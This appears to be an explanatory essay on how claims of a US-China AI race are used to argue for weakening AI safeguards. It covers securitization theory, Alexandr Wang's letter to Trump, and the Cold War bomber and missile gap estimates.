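# How claims of an AI race are built and used to relax safeguards

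## What is meant by an AI race, and which safeguards are in question?

On May 21, 2026, President Donald Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI hours before the planned White House ceremony. The order would have let companies show the government their most powerful new models before releasing them. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

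Trump was drawing on what critics call the AI race narrative, in which countries compete to be first or dominant in AI, with grave consequences for the loser. The race argument is that this competition requires a particular policy, often that a government weaken, delay or drop a safeguard because a rival, usually China, would otherwise win. A safeguard is any rule, review or duty meant to protect safety or rights, whether in a law, an executive order or a company's own policy. International relations scholars use the term securitization for the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures.

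The race narrative appears in official US policy and statements. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" human-level AI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). In July 2025 the Trump administration published "Winning the AI Race", a plan with over 90 policy actions. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* criticizes the plan for leaving open what the race is for. When a reporter asked Trump in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he answered that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

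China was the reason Trump gave in public for postponing the order in May, but it may not have been the deciding one. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites people who knew of the plans and said several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar. On June 2 Trump signed a nearly identical order, which gives the government up to 30 days with a new model, down from up to 90 in the May draft.

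### Four contests that share a name

People use "race" for at least four contests, and the prize differs in each.

The most dramatic is the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Some expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and expect its first owner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give it lasting dominance over all rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. In this doctrine, AI systems take over AI research, so the leader's systems build better systems, and even a small gap widens with every round. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, or missile defenses good enough to neutralize a nuclear deterrent.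 After that it can disarm its opponents with little loss to itself and shut down their AI programs by threat or force. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who made this case in 2024, thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

This contest has something like a finish line. It also rests on the assumption that the winner can control what it has built. Rendall and colleagues think a race makes such control less likely, because each side has a reason to skimp on safety.

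The contest over diffusion, the spread of AI through an economy or across the world, has no such line. A country could build the best model and still do badly at diffusion. Trump's July 2025 order on AI exports, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, treats the two as separate goals. The United States must lead in frontier models (the most capable at a given time) and must also see American AI "adopted worldwide". Dan Wang, who writes on Chinese technology, thinks the second goal matters more than Silicon Valley supposes. In a letter that Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Wang points out that Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have found willing customers abroad, sometimes including American companies. Wang advises the United States to build more power plants, revive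 manufacturing and help firms and workers put AI to use.

Armed forces are already competing to field military AI. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) describes the Pentagon's Maven system, which helped planners select over 1,000 Iranian targets in 24 hours, and Ukrainian drones that lock onto a target by themselves, so jamming the link to the pilot no longer stops them. Each side wants to act faster than its enemy, and Späth expects that pressure to gradually weaken the human check before a strike.

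The last kind of race is ordinary economic competition for growth, industries and profits. Governments seldom separate it from the others. PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, a Darmstadt research group's summary of its study of AI policy, reports that economic and security interests mix with a desire for status. But two economies can both grow richer from AI, so "losing" this contest may mean little more than gaining less.

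Many scholars would reserve the term "arms race" for military competition. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend to reject the label for AI competition as a whole, mainly because AI, unlike a missile, is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy. They accept that the wider competition could include an arms race in military applications. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, say the metaphor distorts how AI develops and propose "geopolitical innovation race" instead. Eslami, Vieira and colleagues, in *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races*, use the term for command systems and military doctrine, which is the use most scholars accept.

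If superintelligence would let its owner disarm everyone else, the race to AGI is also an arms race, whatever other uses the technology has, and Rendall and colleagues describe it as one. The choice of label therefore depends partly on whether one believes superintelligence would give its owner that decisive strategic advantage. Späth distinguishes between states, arguing that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, while other states can get by with models built elsewhere.

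The distinctions matter because a speaker can switch from one race to another without anyone noticing. The speaker might take the warning of disaster for the loser from the AGI race and the evidence of China's strength from its factories and exports, then use both to attack a rule on how landlords screen tenants. Both claims could be true without showing that the rule should be relaxed.

### The race argument, step by step

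Written out in full, the argument for relaxing a safeguard needs six premises:

1. The rival is close.
2. The rival seeks the same prize.
3. Coming second would be disastrous.
4. The safeguard slows us.
5. The delay is large enough to change who wins.
6. The loss outweighs the harm that the safeguard prevents.

Hardly anyone states all six premises. The usual version, as summed up by the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, is that regulation must be minimal because too much of it would slow innovation and let China win. This states the fourth premise and goes straight to the fifth. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) identifies and rejects three hidden assumptions in the same reasoning: that a burst of unregulated development produces a durable lead, that rules place a prohibitive burden on innovation, and that racing without them makes a country safer on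 balance. Abiri sets aside whether the race metaphor fits, so the two premises about the rival's position and aims need separate treatment.

The conclusion does not follow if any one of the premises is false. If the rival is years behind, a review that lasts weeks does not change who finishes first. If the rival mainly wants something else, such as automated factories, a slower America does not hand it superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to build superintelligence. If coming second is merely unpleasant, there is no emergency. Roggeveen draws a comparison with nuclear weapons. The Second World War would surely have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first, but it is less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made as much difference in the Cold War.

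Whether a safeguard slows anything depends on its design. A company can keep training its next model while officials test the finished one. If a safeguard does cause a delay, that delay should be compared with the lead. If the United States is six months ahead and a review delays it by one month, it is still five months ahead. A single one-month delay changes who comes first only if the lead is under a month, though delays could add up if each model had to wait for the one before. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's view could fairly reply that if months are decisive, losing one hurts even a country that stays ahead.

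Two of the premises, that the rival is close and that second place would be a disaster, are also in tension. A rival close enough to overtake is usually close enough to catch up soon after losing. Wang expects Chinese labs to follow closely if American labs reach superintelligence, and notes that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Second place would therefore be a disaster only if the winner's advantage became permanent almost at once. The argument depends heavily on this claim, which is the most disputed part of the dominance doctrine.

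The sixth premise is a weighing, and a little algebra helps. Let *p* be the amount by which the safeguard raises the chance of losing, *L* the cost of losing, and *H* the expected harm that the safeguard prevents. On this reckoning, relaxing the safeguard makes sense only if

*p* × *L* > *H*.

An enormous *L* does not settle the matter, since *p* may be close to zero. Someone who gives each of the first five premises a four-in-five chance, and treats them as independent, should expect all five to hold only about one time in three. But one in three is a lot if the loss is permanent subjugation. The race argument is hardest to dismiss here, because it doesn't require certainty about any premise, only that *p* times *L* exceed *H*. But *H* can be enormous as well. When the safeguard lowers the odds of humans losing control of a superintelligence, the stakes on both sides are about the same size,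 so the size of *L* no longer strengthens the race argument.

A person can accept all of this and still believe the rivalry is real. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger, but in September 2026 he asked the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, then asks which capabilities a "lead" covers, how large it is and how long it lasts. Abiri accepts that AI raises real national security problems and concludes that they call for stronger rules.

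Many objections to safeguards have nothing to do with China. Lennett quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who worries that orders like the one from June 2026 give officials more ways to control how companies design algorithms. Facts about Chinese models don't affect whether he is right.

### The safeguards and the law behind them

Six kinds of safeguard come up repeatedly in these disputes. Critics accuse them of slowing different things.

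| Safeguard | What it involves | What critics say it slows |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing and reporting | Checks for dangerous abilities before release; reports to government | The release of frontier models |
| State AI laws | Rules on chatbots, employers' use of AI, catastrophic risk | Companies that must follow many sets of rules |
| Anti-discrimination and privacy rules | Limits on biased decisions and on the use of personal data | Adoption by employers, lenders and others |
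| Copyright | Limits on copying protected works to train models | Access to training data |
| Environmental review | Study of a project's effects before construction | Data centers and power plants |
| Limits on weapons | Human judgment over the use of force; bans on some uses | Military AI in the field |

The rows overlap because a state law can deal with bias or testing. Levy (2026) reports in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that state lawmakers have retreated from broad bills, including some that would have held developers accountable for bias, to narrower ones on how chatbots interact with children, how employers use AI and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe.

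One of the three layers of American law that matter here is the executive order, an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can use only the powers that the Constitution or Congress has given the president, and a later president can revoke it. President Joe Biden's 2023 order dealt with privacy and algorithmic discrimination, among much else, and applied mainly to the government itself. AGORA, a database of AI policy, now lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, appears modest. Companies take part voluntarily, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license, and the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

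A federal statute is stronger than an executive order. Congress passes it, the president normally signs it, and it can bind private companies until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. States pass their own laws, which stand unless they conflict with the Constitution or federal law. When federal law overrides a state law, lawyers call it preemption. An executive order cannot ordinarily preempt state law on its own, which helps explain why states kept legislating after Trump warned them in December 2025 not to regulate AI.

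Opponents of state rules have therefore turned to Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but it never became law. Abiri recounts that its backers warned of losing the AI arms race to China. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a milder House proposal from June 2026. Preemption need not weaken protection overall. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a Senate draft that would override state AI laws but would also let the federal government block unsafe models and give AI companies a legal duty to take reasonable steps against harm, known as a duty of care.

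Unlike the United States, the European Union has a single law, the AI Act, adopted in 2024. It applies directly to companies in every member state and to foreign firms that sell there. The act bans a few uses of AI, sets requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring, and sets separate ones for makers of general-purpose models. As Hatz notes, its approach to risk comes from product-safety law, so the act is closer to the rules for machinery or toys than to arms control.

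## How does presenting something as a threat to survival change politics?

The EU's product-safety approach keeps AI within ordinary politics. Legislators weigh benefits against harms, companies lobby, courts settle disputes, and a later parliament can change the rules. Securitization theory describes how a speaker takes an issue out of this process. The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver set out the basic idea in his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*. Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed it into a fuller framework in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the central text of the Copenhagen School.

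Wæver borrowed from the philosophy of language the idea that some utterances do things as well as describe them. A person who says "I promise" makes a promise by saying it. Wæver thinks the word "security" works in a similar way when someone speaks for a state. By calling a development a security problem, an official claims a special right to use whatever means will stop it. The claim has force because survival comes before everything else. If the state might cease to exist, the debate about school budgets and the usual procedures can wait.

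### From a warning to an exceptional measure

In the 1998 framework, a securitizing actor is often a leader, an official or a lobbyist. The actor makes a securitizing move by presenting something as a threat to the survival of a referent object, such as a nation or its democracy, and asking an audience to accept exceptional measures. E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border* quotes the book's description of these as "emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind". If the audience refuses, the move fails and the issue stays in ordinary politics.

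The book lists three conditions that help a move succeed. First, the speaker tells a story with a threat to survival, a point of no return and a way out. Second, the speaker has authority with the audience. Third, the threat resembles things people already associate with danger, such as tanks on a border.

Buzan and his coauthors wrote little about who the audience is. *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) reviews later attempts to define it. One of these distinguishes moral support from a formal mandate, such as a vote in a legislature, using the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003 as its case. Tony Blair did not win over the public, but Parliament's approval was enough for the war to go ahead. So it makes sense to look first for the audience that can authorize the policy, which is the president for an executive order and Congress for preemption. Public opinion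 influences both indirectly.

Thierry Balzacq also gives more weight to context. In the Copenhagen version, the act of speaking can itself change the situation. Balzacq thinks the situation matters independently of what is said, so the same words may persuade people one year and sound absurd in another.

Researchers in the Paris School, among them Didier Bigo, doubt that turning an issue into a security matter requires a dramatic speech. They study police officers, border guards and intelligence officers, who treat migration, terrorism and drug trafficking as the same kind of problem in their databases and daily routines. Balzacq and colleagues describe a study of airport waiting zones for foreigners, which look like an exceptional measure but which governments set up through ordinary laws. Officials can likewise treat an AI model as a security matter through a defense contract or an export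 license form without anyone declaring an emergency, and a researcher who looks only at speeches would miss this.

Issues can also stop being treated as threats to survival, which Wæver calls desecuritization. His main case is détente in Cold War Europe. Communist governments treated almost any contact with the West as a threat to their survival, which gave them an excuse to crack down. Western politicians such as Willy Brandt tried to take the excuse away by reassuring these governments about their borders. The two sides could then negotiate over issues such as human rights. Wæver summed up the aim as "less security, more politics!" He thinks détente softened the regimes before the revolutions of 1989, but doesn't credit it with causing them. In 1989, claiming a threat to survival stopped working because nobody in the ruling elites wanted to step forward and call for order.

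### Wang's letter, line by line

On January 21, 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post*. Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. According to *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (Albergotti, 2025), the advertisement had a single message, "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war," and pointed readers to a five-step plan. The plan, which Scale AI published as a letter to the president, contains most of the elements of a securitizing move.

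| Element | In the letter | Fit with the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The head of a company that works for leading AI labs and the Defense Department | Has standing with officials, but no power to act |
| Threat | The Chinese government, which is investing "at an unprecedented pace" | Good: a rival with intentions |
| Referent object | America's "global leadership" in AI | Weak: a country can lose leadership and survive |
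| Point of no return | The risk of "falling and staying behind" | Good, though Wang gives no reason why the loss would last |
| Audience | Trump, then Congress and technology executives | Good: people who can authorize the measures |
| Way out | Five steps, beginning in the first 100 days | Urgent, but mostly ordinary policy |

The word "war" in the third row makes coming second in AI sound like a threat to survival. Wæver's test for a security problem is whether it decides if the state is "to be or not to be". A country that comes second in AI would normally still exist, but one that fights a war can lose everything. Wang has made the link more directly elsewhere, having long warned that Chinese progress in AI could produce a military advantage over the United States and make war more likely.

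Wang's proposals are milder than his language. He asks the government to spend more and to spend differently. By his figures, about 90 percent of federal AI investment goes to algorithms, whereas leading companies spend roughly 60 percent on computing power, 30 percent on data and 10 percent on algorithms. He also wants a workforce task force that would review "all relevant regulations", federal data that AI systems can use by 2027, and cheaper energy. His fifth step is about safety. He proposes sector-by-sector rules, tests of frontier models, a search for gaps in existing rules, and standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and he does not ask the government to drop safeguards. In an interview with Albergotti, though, he ranked leadership above safety: "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal." The Japan Times reported that his requests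 to Congress that April included avoiding an onerous patchwork of state-level rules. A speaker can use the same warning, unchanged, to support that request.

Wang had an obvious interest here, since his company sells data and he was asking the government to spend much more on it. Albergotti calls it a "huge mistake" to dismiss such proposals as self-interested hype. That seems right in that people who stand to profit from a claim can still be correct, but one would still want to check the evidence for it.

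Showing that the move succeeded would require evidence that a body with the power to act set aside a rule it would have kept without the warning, and gave the Chinese threat as its reason. The available evidence falls well short of this. Axios' *Global AI fight* (2025) recounts Wang's appearance at a technology conference in Doha in February 2025, where an Axios moderator asked the audience for a show of hands on his slogan. Most people disagreed with him, according to TechCrunch's *Web Summit attendees aren't buying Scale AI CEO’s push for America* (2025). But that audience had no authority over American law and little reason to care whether America wins.

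Congress matters more, and it was friendlier. "You're becoming a regular up here," a Republican member told Wang in April. In *Statement by Alexandr Wang* (2025), his testimony for that hearing, Wang opened by thanking the committee for its bipartisan interest in American leadership. The warm reception also suggests that his listeners already agreed with him. The same problem arises with the White House. Wang told Albergotti that he had found "completely uniform excitement" about AI among incoming officials, so the fact that similar ideas later appeared in Trump's policy doesn't prove that the advertisement persuaded anyone.

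The broader race claim has been somewhat more successful than this one advertisement. The House vote for a moratorium on state AI rules was a formal mandate of sorts, but only from one chamber. Trump's refusal to sign the order on model testing also fits the pattern, but he soon signed a nearly identical order.

### Why an emergency can remove rules

In Wæver's examples, governments use an emergency to justify taking more power, through censorship, secret police and, as a last resort, tanks. Officials and executives who invoke an AI race also say the nation is in danger, but they then ask for fewer rules.

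The phrase about rules that would otherwise bind does not specify whom they bind. In Cold War Europe the state handled defense itself, so the relevant rules limited the state. Most frontier AI, however, is built by private companies. *The AI Security Bubble* (2026), a conference paper, contrasts past arms races, driven largely by public bodies such as the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, with the present, when advanced defense technology increasingly comes from partnerships with Silicon Valley and Hangzhou. *Securitisation Theory*, an introduction for students from E-International Relations, recommends asking of any security claim who is to be made secure, from what, and by whom. If American AI companies are the ones expected to provide security, then rules on those companies look like obstacles to national defense, and the exceptional measure is to lift them.

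*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, a 2025 literature review by He and Heeks, reports a common criticism that large technology firms use the rhetoric both to escape regulation and to obtain public money. A company that has persuaded the government that it is part of the nation's defense can ask for both without contradiction, even though the combination can look hypocritical. Armies also want both bigger budgets and fewer restrictions. Whether the company deserves either depends on whether the threat and its role in defending against it are real.

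Government power may grow in some areas while deregulation reduces it in others. Federal preemption shifts power from the states to Washington, and export controls directly restrict companies' sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines abroad. Export controls and deregulation follow from the same reasoning. A government can widen its lead by slowing its rival, which calls for new rules on what companies sell, or by speeding up its own side, which may call for fewer rules on what they build.

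But the race claim doesn't settle whether to have export controls. Phenomenal World (2025) describes how the Trump administration reversed some of its chip controls, and security experts and former officials from Trump's first term protested that this endangered America's economic and military edge in AI. Selling chips to China is a mistake if the aim is to keep it from training better models. It may help if the aim is for the world to run on American technology, because withholding chips gives Chinese chipmakers a captive market. Both camps can say that America must win, but they disagree about how, and often about which of the contests described earlier they are in.

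Some of this may be lobbying in warlike language rather than securitization. If Congress debates a preemption bill for months, amends it and then votes, the procedure is normal politics, however warlike the speeches. But governments can also create exceptional arrangements through routine legislation, as they did with the airport waiting zones. A better sign than the procedure may be whether opponents of a safeguard still have to show that it does more harm than good. When mentioning China is accepted in place of that argument, the issue has left ordinary politics, even if the committee hearings go on as before.

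### The rival's AI or AI itself

The threat can also be AI in general, rather than Chinese AI in particular. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The referent object here is humanity, and Buzan and Wæver use the term macrosecuritization for claims on this scale. If AI in general is the danger, safeguards are part of the defense, but they may hinder the defense if the danger is a rival's AI.

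Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, looked for both claims in American debate. They collected 25 "speech acts" from government bodies, technical organizations and experts, and two news outlets, CNN and the *New York Times*. They labeled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" or "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. Most of the technical and scientific texts described a threat to humanity. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay was an exception, describing a threat to the "free world" from rivals such as China.

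Some government texts named an enemy and called for urgent action, which the article calls threat-based securitization. Others described conditions that might lead to harm and proposed ways to manage them, which it calls risk-based securitization. The clearest contrast is between the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress, and Biden's 2023 executive order. The report referred to China 696 times. "Militarization" made up 10.67 percent of all codings in the report and 1.60 percent in the order, while "regulation" made up 3.34 percent and 20.32 percent, respectively.

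These figures partly reflect what each document was for, since a commission on national security is likely to write more about enemies than an order about consumer protection, privacy and testing. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells treat institutional mandate as one explanation. They also suspect that the party in power matters, since most of the threat-based government texts date from Trump's first term, but call this inconclusive. A sample of 25 hand-picked texts is enough to show that two ways of talking exist, but not how common each is.

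The more useful part of the article discusses when the claims of national security conflict with those of everyone's security. Some measures serve both. If the US government makes AI companies protect the weights (the trained parameters) of their best models so that China can't steal them, this also keeps the models away from terrorists and slows a reckless spread of capabilities. The United States gave up biological weapons partly to keep them from spreading to its adversaries, and this made the whole world a little safer. In other cases, pursuing national security makes everyone less safe. Each side militarizes the technology and cuts corners to stay ahead, and in the extreme case one attacks the other's data centers to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage.

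When the claims do conflict, the national one usually wins. Buzan and Wæver suggest that a state or a civilization holds people's loyalty better than humanity does because it has a clear "other" to define itself against. Wæver gave a related reason in an earlier essay, where he doubted that the environment belonged in security politics at all, since security traditionally concerns one will trying to override another and nobody intends climate change. By that standard, an ordinary software failure doesn't fit either, but people who fear losing control of a superintelligence are worried about a system that pursues its own goals. Such a system would be an opponent of a sort, though so far it is harder to picture than the Chinese government.

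Governments may be able to adopt AI safeguards without treating AI as an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on training and test results, and that regulators routinely ask drugmakers and the aviation industry for similar information. They prefer ordinary rulemaking where possible, but expect that monitoring and controlling every system above a certain capability would probably require securitizing AI first.

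### What governments do after AI becomes a security matter

Agreement that AI is dangerous tells a civil servant very little about what to write in the rulebook. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to find out what the EU, the United States and China each mean by "safety" in official texts from 2023 to 2025. They moved a window of 15 words along each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together. To remove pairs that co-occur only because both words are common, they used a measure called normalized pointwise mutual information:

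NPMI(*x*, *y*) = ln[*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))] / −ln *p*(*x*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of windows that contain the word *x*, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both *x* and *y*. The score is 1 if the words always appear together and 0 if they appear together as often as chance would predict.

The word most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" in the EU texts (0.517), "robustness" in the American texts (0.383) and "stability" in the Chinese texts (0.242), where the term is *anquan*, which means both safety and security. Guo and Zhang conclude that the same vocabulary refers to certifying a product in the EU, tuning a system in the United States and protecting social order in China. They think this makes coordination very hard even between governments that want it.

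The finding that Americans understand safety as an engineering property is fragile, because it appears to rest on a single mention each of "robustness" and "reliability", the next word on the list. A word that occurs once in a text falls into 15 successive windows, and each of these words appears in exactly 15 windows of the American texts. The European result looks solid, because "health" appears in 975 windows of the EU texts, which requires at least 65 mentions. The Chinese texts mention "stability" at least nine times.

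Guo and Zhang also argue that if the three governments are regulating different things, they aren't competing over a single asset. This doesn't follow, because two countries can write quite different rules for cars and still compete to sell them. In their Chinese results, the terms close to *anquan* include testing, risk grading and filing with the authorities, so China has safeguards of its own, whatever their purpose. An American who says that a review would hand victory to an unregulated rival overlooks these safeguards.

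### Objections to the theory

The most practical complaint about the theory is that researchers don't agree on how to tell when a securitizing move has succeeded. Some treat a change in policy as success, but policies change by degrees and for many reasons. Stritzel (2007) complained that researchers applied the theory in contradictory ways, and Balzacq and colleagues note that researchers mostly pick successful cases, which makes securitization look easier than it is. Naming the deciding audience and the expected measure in advance helps, as with Wang's letter, but officials may still cite a threat to justify what they already wanted to do.

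A second objection is that the theory gives no way to distinguish a real threat from an invented one. Wæver accepts this, because he holds that something is a security problem when elites declare it to be one, and that there is no authentic security apart from such declarations for critics to appeal to. The theory is therefore useful for studying how arguments work, but of little use in deciding whether to relax a rule. That decision requires testing the premises about China and about safeguards with other evidence. Scholars of threat inflation do try to separate real threats from exaggerated ones, by comparing what officials claimed with what a disinterested analyst would have concluded at the time.

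The theory's critical tone can also mislead, because many who use it assume that securitizing an issue is a trick or at least a mistake. He and Heeks reviewed 62 academic publications on the "AI cold war" along with major policy documents, and found mostly critics but also a serious case for treating AI as a security issue. Most AI has military as well as civilian uses, software is harder to contain within borders than missiles are, and armed forces are already investing heavily. Some of the critics' evidence is now out of date. To show that the Chinese threat was exaggerated, the review cites company valuations from 2020 and a count of 61 notable American models against 15 Chinese ones, both of which predate DeepSeek's January 2025 release. The critics may still be right about the danger of a spiral, in which American alarm feeds Chinese alarm. Jinghan Zeng, whose work the review cites,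 found that Beijing also securitizes AI, to mobilize local governments, companies and the public.

The security scholar Rita Floyd has argued that securitization can be justified, but only if the threat to survival is real, the thing under threat deserves protection, and the response fits the threat. The race argument could meet these demanding conditions in some form. If a hostile government were close to a technology that would let it disarm everyone else, the first condition would hold. A democracy's independence would satisfy the second more easily than its "leadership" would, since no country has a right to be first. The third has to be checked for each measure separately. Stopping the theft of model weights would directly hinder a rival trying to catch up, but it is much harder to see how repealing a rule on biased hiring software would protect the country from Chinese superintelligence.

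## What did the Cold War bomber and missile gaps get wrong, and why were they believed?

Floyd's first condition, that the threat be real, is hard to check while a rivalry lasts. It is now easier to check for the Cold War, because the American government has declassified many of its estimates of Soviet strength. Twice in the 1950s, many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead, first in bombers and then in missiles, although the United States led both times.

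Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall, political scientists who edited a 2009 book on the politics of fear after the September 11 attacks, define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify, which excludes honest mistakes. They group the explanations for it into four types. In realist explanations, leaders can't see a rival's plans, so they assume the worst, or exaggerate to win support for defenses they think the country needs. Domestic-political explanations focus on groups at home that benefit, such as a party, an armed service or a manufacturer. In psychological explanations, sincere people make errors because they tend to fit ambiguous evidence to what they already believe. Constructivists, whose approach is close to that of securitization scholars, study how a society's shared ideas about itself and its enemies make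 some claims easy to accept.

Opponents, journalists and experts in a democracy can fail to expose an exaggerated threat. In 2004, Chaim Kaufmann explained how this "marketplace of ideas" failed before the invasion of Iraq. The White House controlled the secret intelligence and could release the parts that helped its case, the public tended to trust the president on foreign affairs, and the press and the opposition did little to check him. The missile gap was different because the president, Dwight Eisenhower, was the chief skeptic, but secrecy still did damage because he could not publish the evidence for his doubts.

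### Bombers in batches of five

In July 1955 American air attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 Bisons, a new Soviet long-range bomber. According to Fred Kaplan, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many planes as they had shown. The analysts worked out the Moscow factory's floor space from German wartime photographs, assumed two shifts of workers and steadily rising efficiency, and added a second factory that they expected the Soviets to build. The National Intelligence Estimate for 1956, the joint view of the American intelligence agencies, concluded that within four or five years the Soviets could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States.

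CIA economists found the mistake by reading tail numbers in photographs of Bison bombers. The numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ended in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was making planes in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. In June 1961, about when the predicted 500 should have been ready, the agencies estimated that the Soviet force had roughly 150 heavy bombers and tankers (CIA, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, 1961).

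The historian Timothy Naftali gave a simpler explanation for the air show at a panel that the JFK Library published as *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. He said the Soviets had flown the same planes past the crowd repeatedly. Kaplan treats this as unconfirmed speculation. Either way, the tail numbers would have revealed the error.

The CIA's skeptics gave up the bomber forecast but still believed that Moscow wanted the means to attack a long list of American targets. They soon came to see Soviet rockets as another way Moscow could get those means.

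### Five hundred missiles

On August 26, 1957, the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. On October 4 it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November a committee that Eisenhower had asked to study early warning and civil defense delivered the Gaither Report. The report was secret, but the press was soon discussing it. The committee feared a "year of maximum danger", when Soviet missiles could destroy so many American bombers on the ground that the United States could not retaliate in strength.

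In December, the intelligence agencies forecast in the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) that the Soviet Union would have a capability with its first 10 missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959, with 100 about a year later, and with 500 two or at most three years after the first 10, or between mid-1960 and mid-1962. The analysts wrote that they had "arbitrarily defined" a substantial force as 500 missiles. They did not get the number by counting factories or launch sites, and Kaplan thinks the Air Force simply carried it over from its bomber forecast.

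The CIA's next estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (August 1958), moved the dates back a little, to 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. It explained in a footnote that the numbers were again arbitrary, chosen to give some measure of Soviet capacity and not to estimate what the Soviets would probably build. It also acknowledged that the analysts had no direct evidence of preparations to produce or deploy ICBMs.

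Newspaper readers got the numbers without the caveats. In July 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop published a year-by-year comparison that he based on US intelligence. Phillips (1959), in *The Growing Missile Gap*, repeated it for readers of *The Reporter* magazine:

| Year | American ICBMs | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 0 | 100 |
| 1960 | 30 | 500 |
| 1961 | 70 | 1,000 |
| 1962 | 130 | 1,500 |
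| 1963 | 130 | 2,000 |

The first two Soviet figures match the earliest dates in the December 1957 estimate. The rest far exceed 500, the highest figure the agencies had given. Phillips, a retired brigadier general, added that the United States had located at least seven ICBM launch sites in western Russia. Nineteen months later, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* reported that the agencies still could not positively identify any operational site outside the known test range.

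Officials made the confusion worse. In early 1959, days after insisting that there was no gap, Defense Secretary Neil McElroy told senators that the Soviets might lead by 3 to 1 in the early 1960s, according to Time's *What About the Missile Gap?*. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* faults such comparisons for setting the missiles that the Soviet Union *could* build against those that the United States *planned* to build. McElroy's successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress in January 1960 that the figures would now reflect what the Soviets would probably do. Lyndon Johnson, who was chairing a Senate hearing on missiles that month, wanted to know why the method had changed. Suspicious senators saw the better method as an attempt to hide the danger.

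Senator John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1958 reelection campaign and his run for president. In October 1960 he told NBC that the Soviets were going to be ahead in "those very decisive weapons of war" in the early 1960s. He also argued, more carefully, that nobody could be certain of the numbers and that the country should err on the side of security. This is the basic argument for racing, and it is reasonable as long as erring in that direction does little harm. Once in office, Kennedy joked on a secretly recorded tape that he had been one of those who put the myth around.

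### What the satellites found

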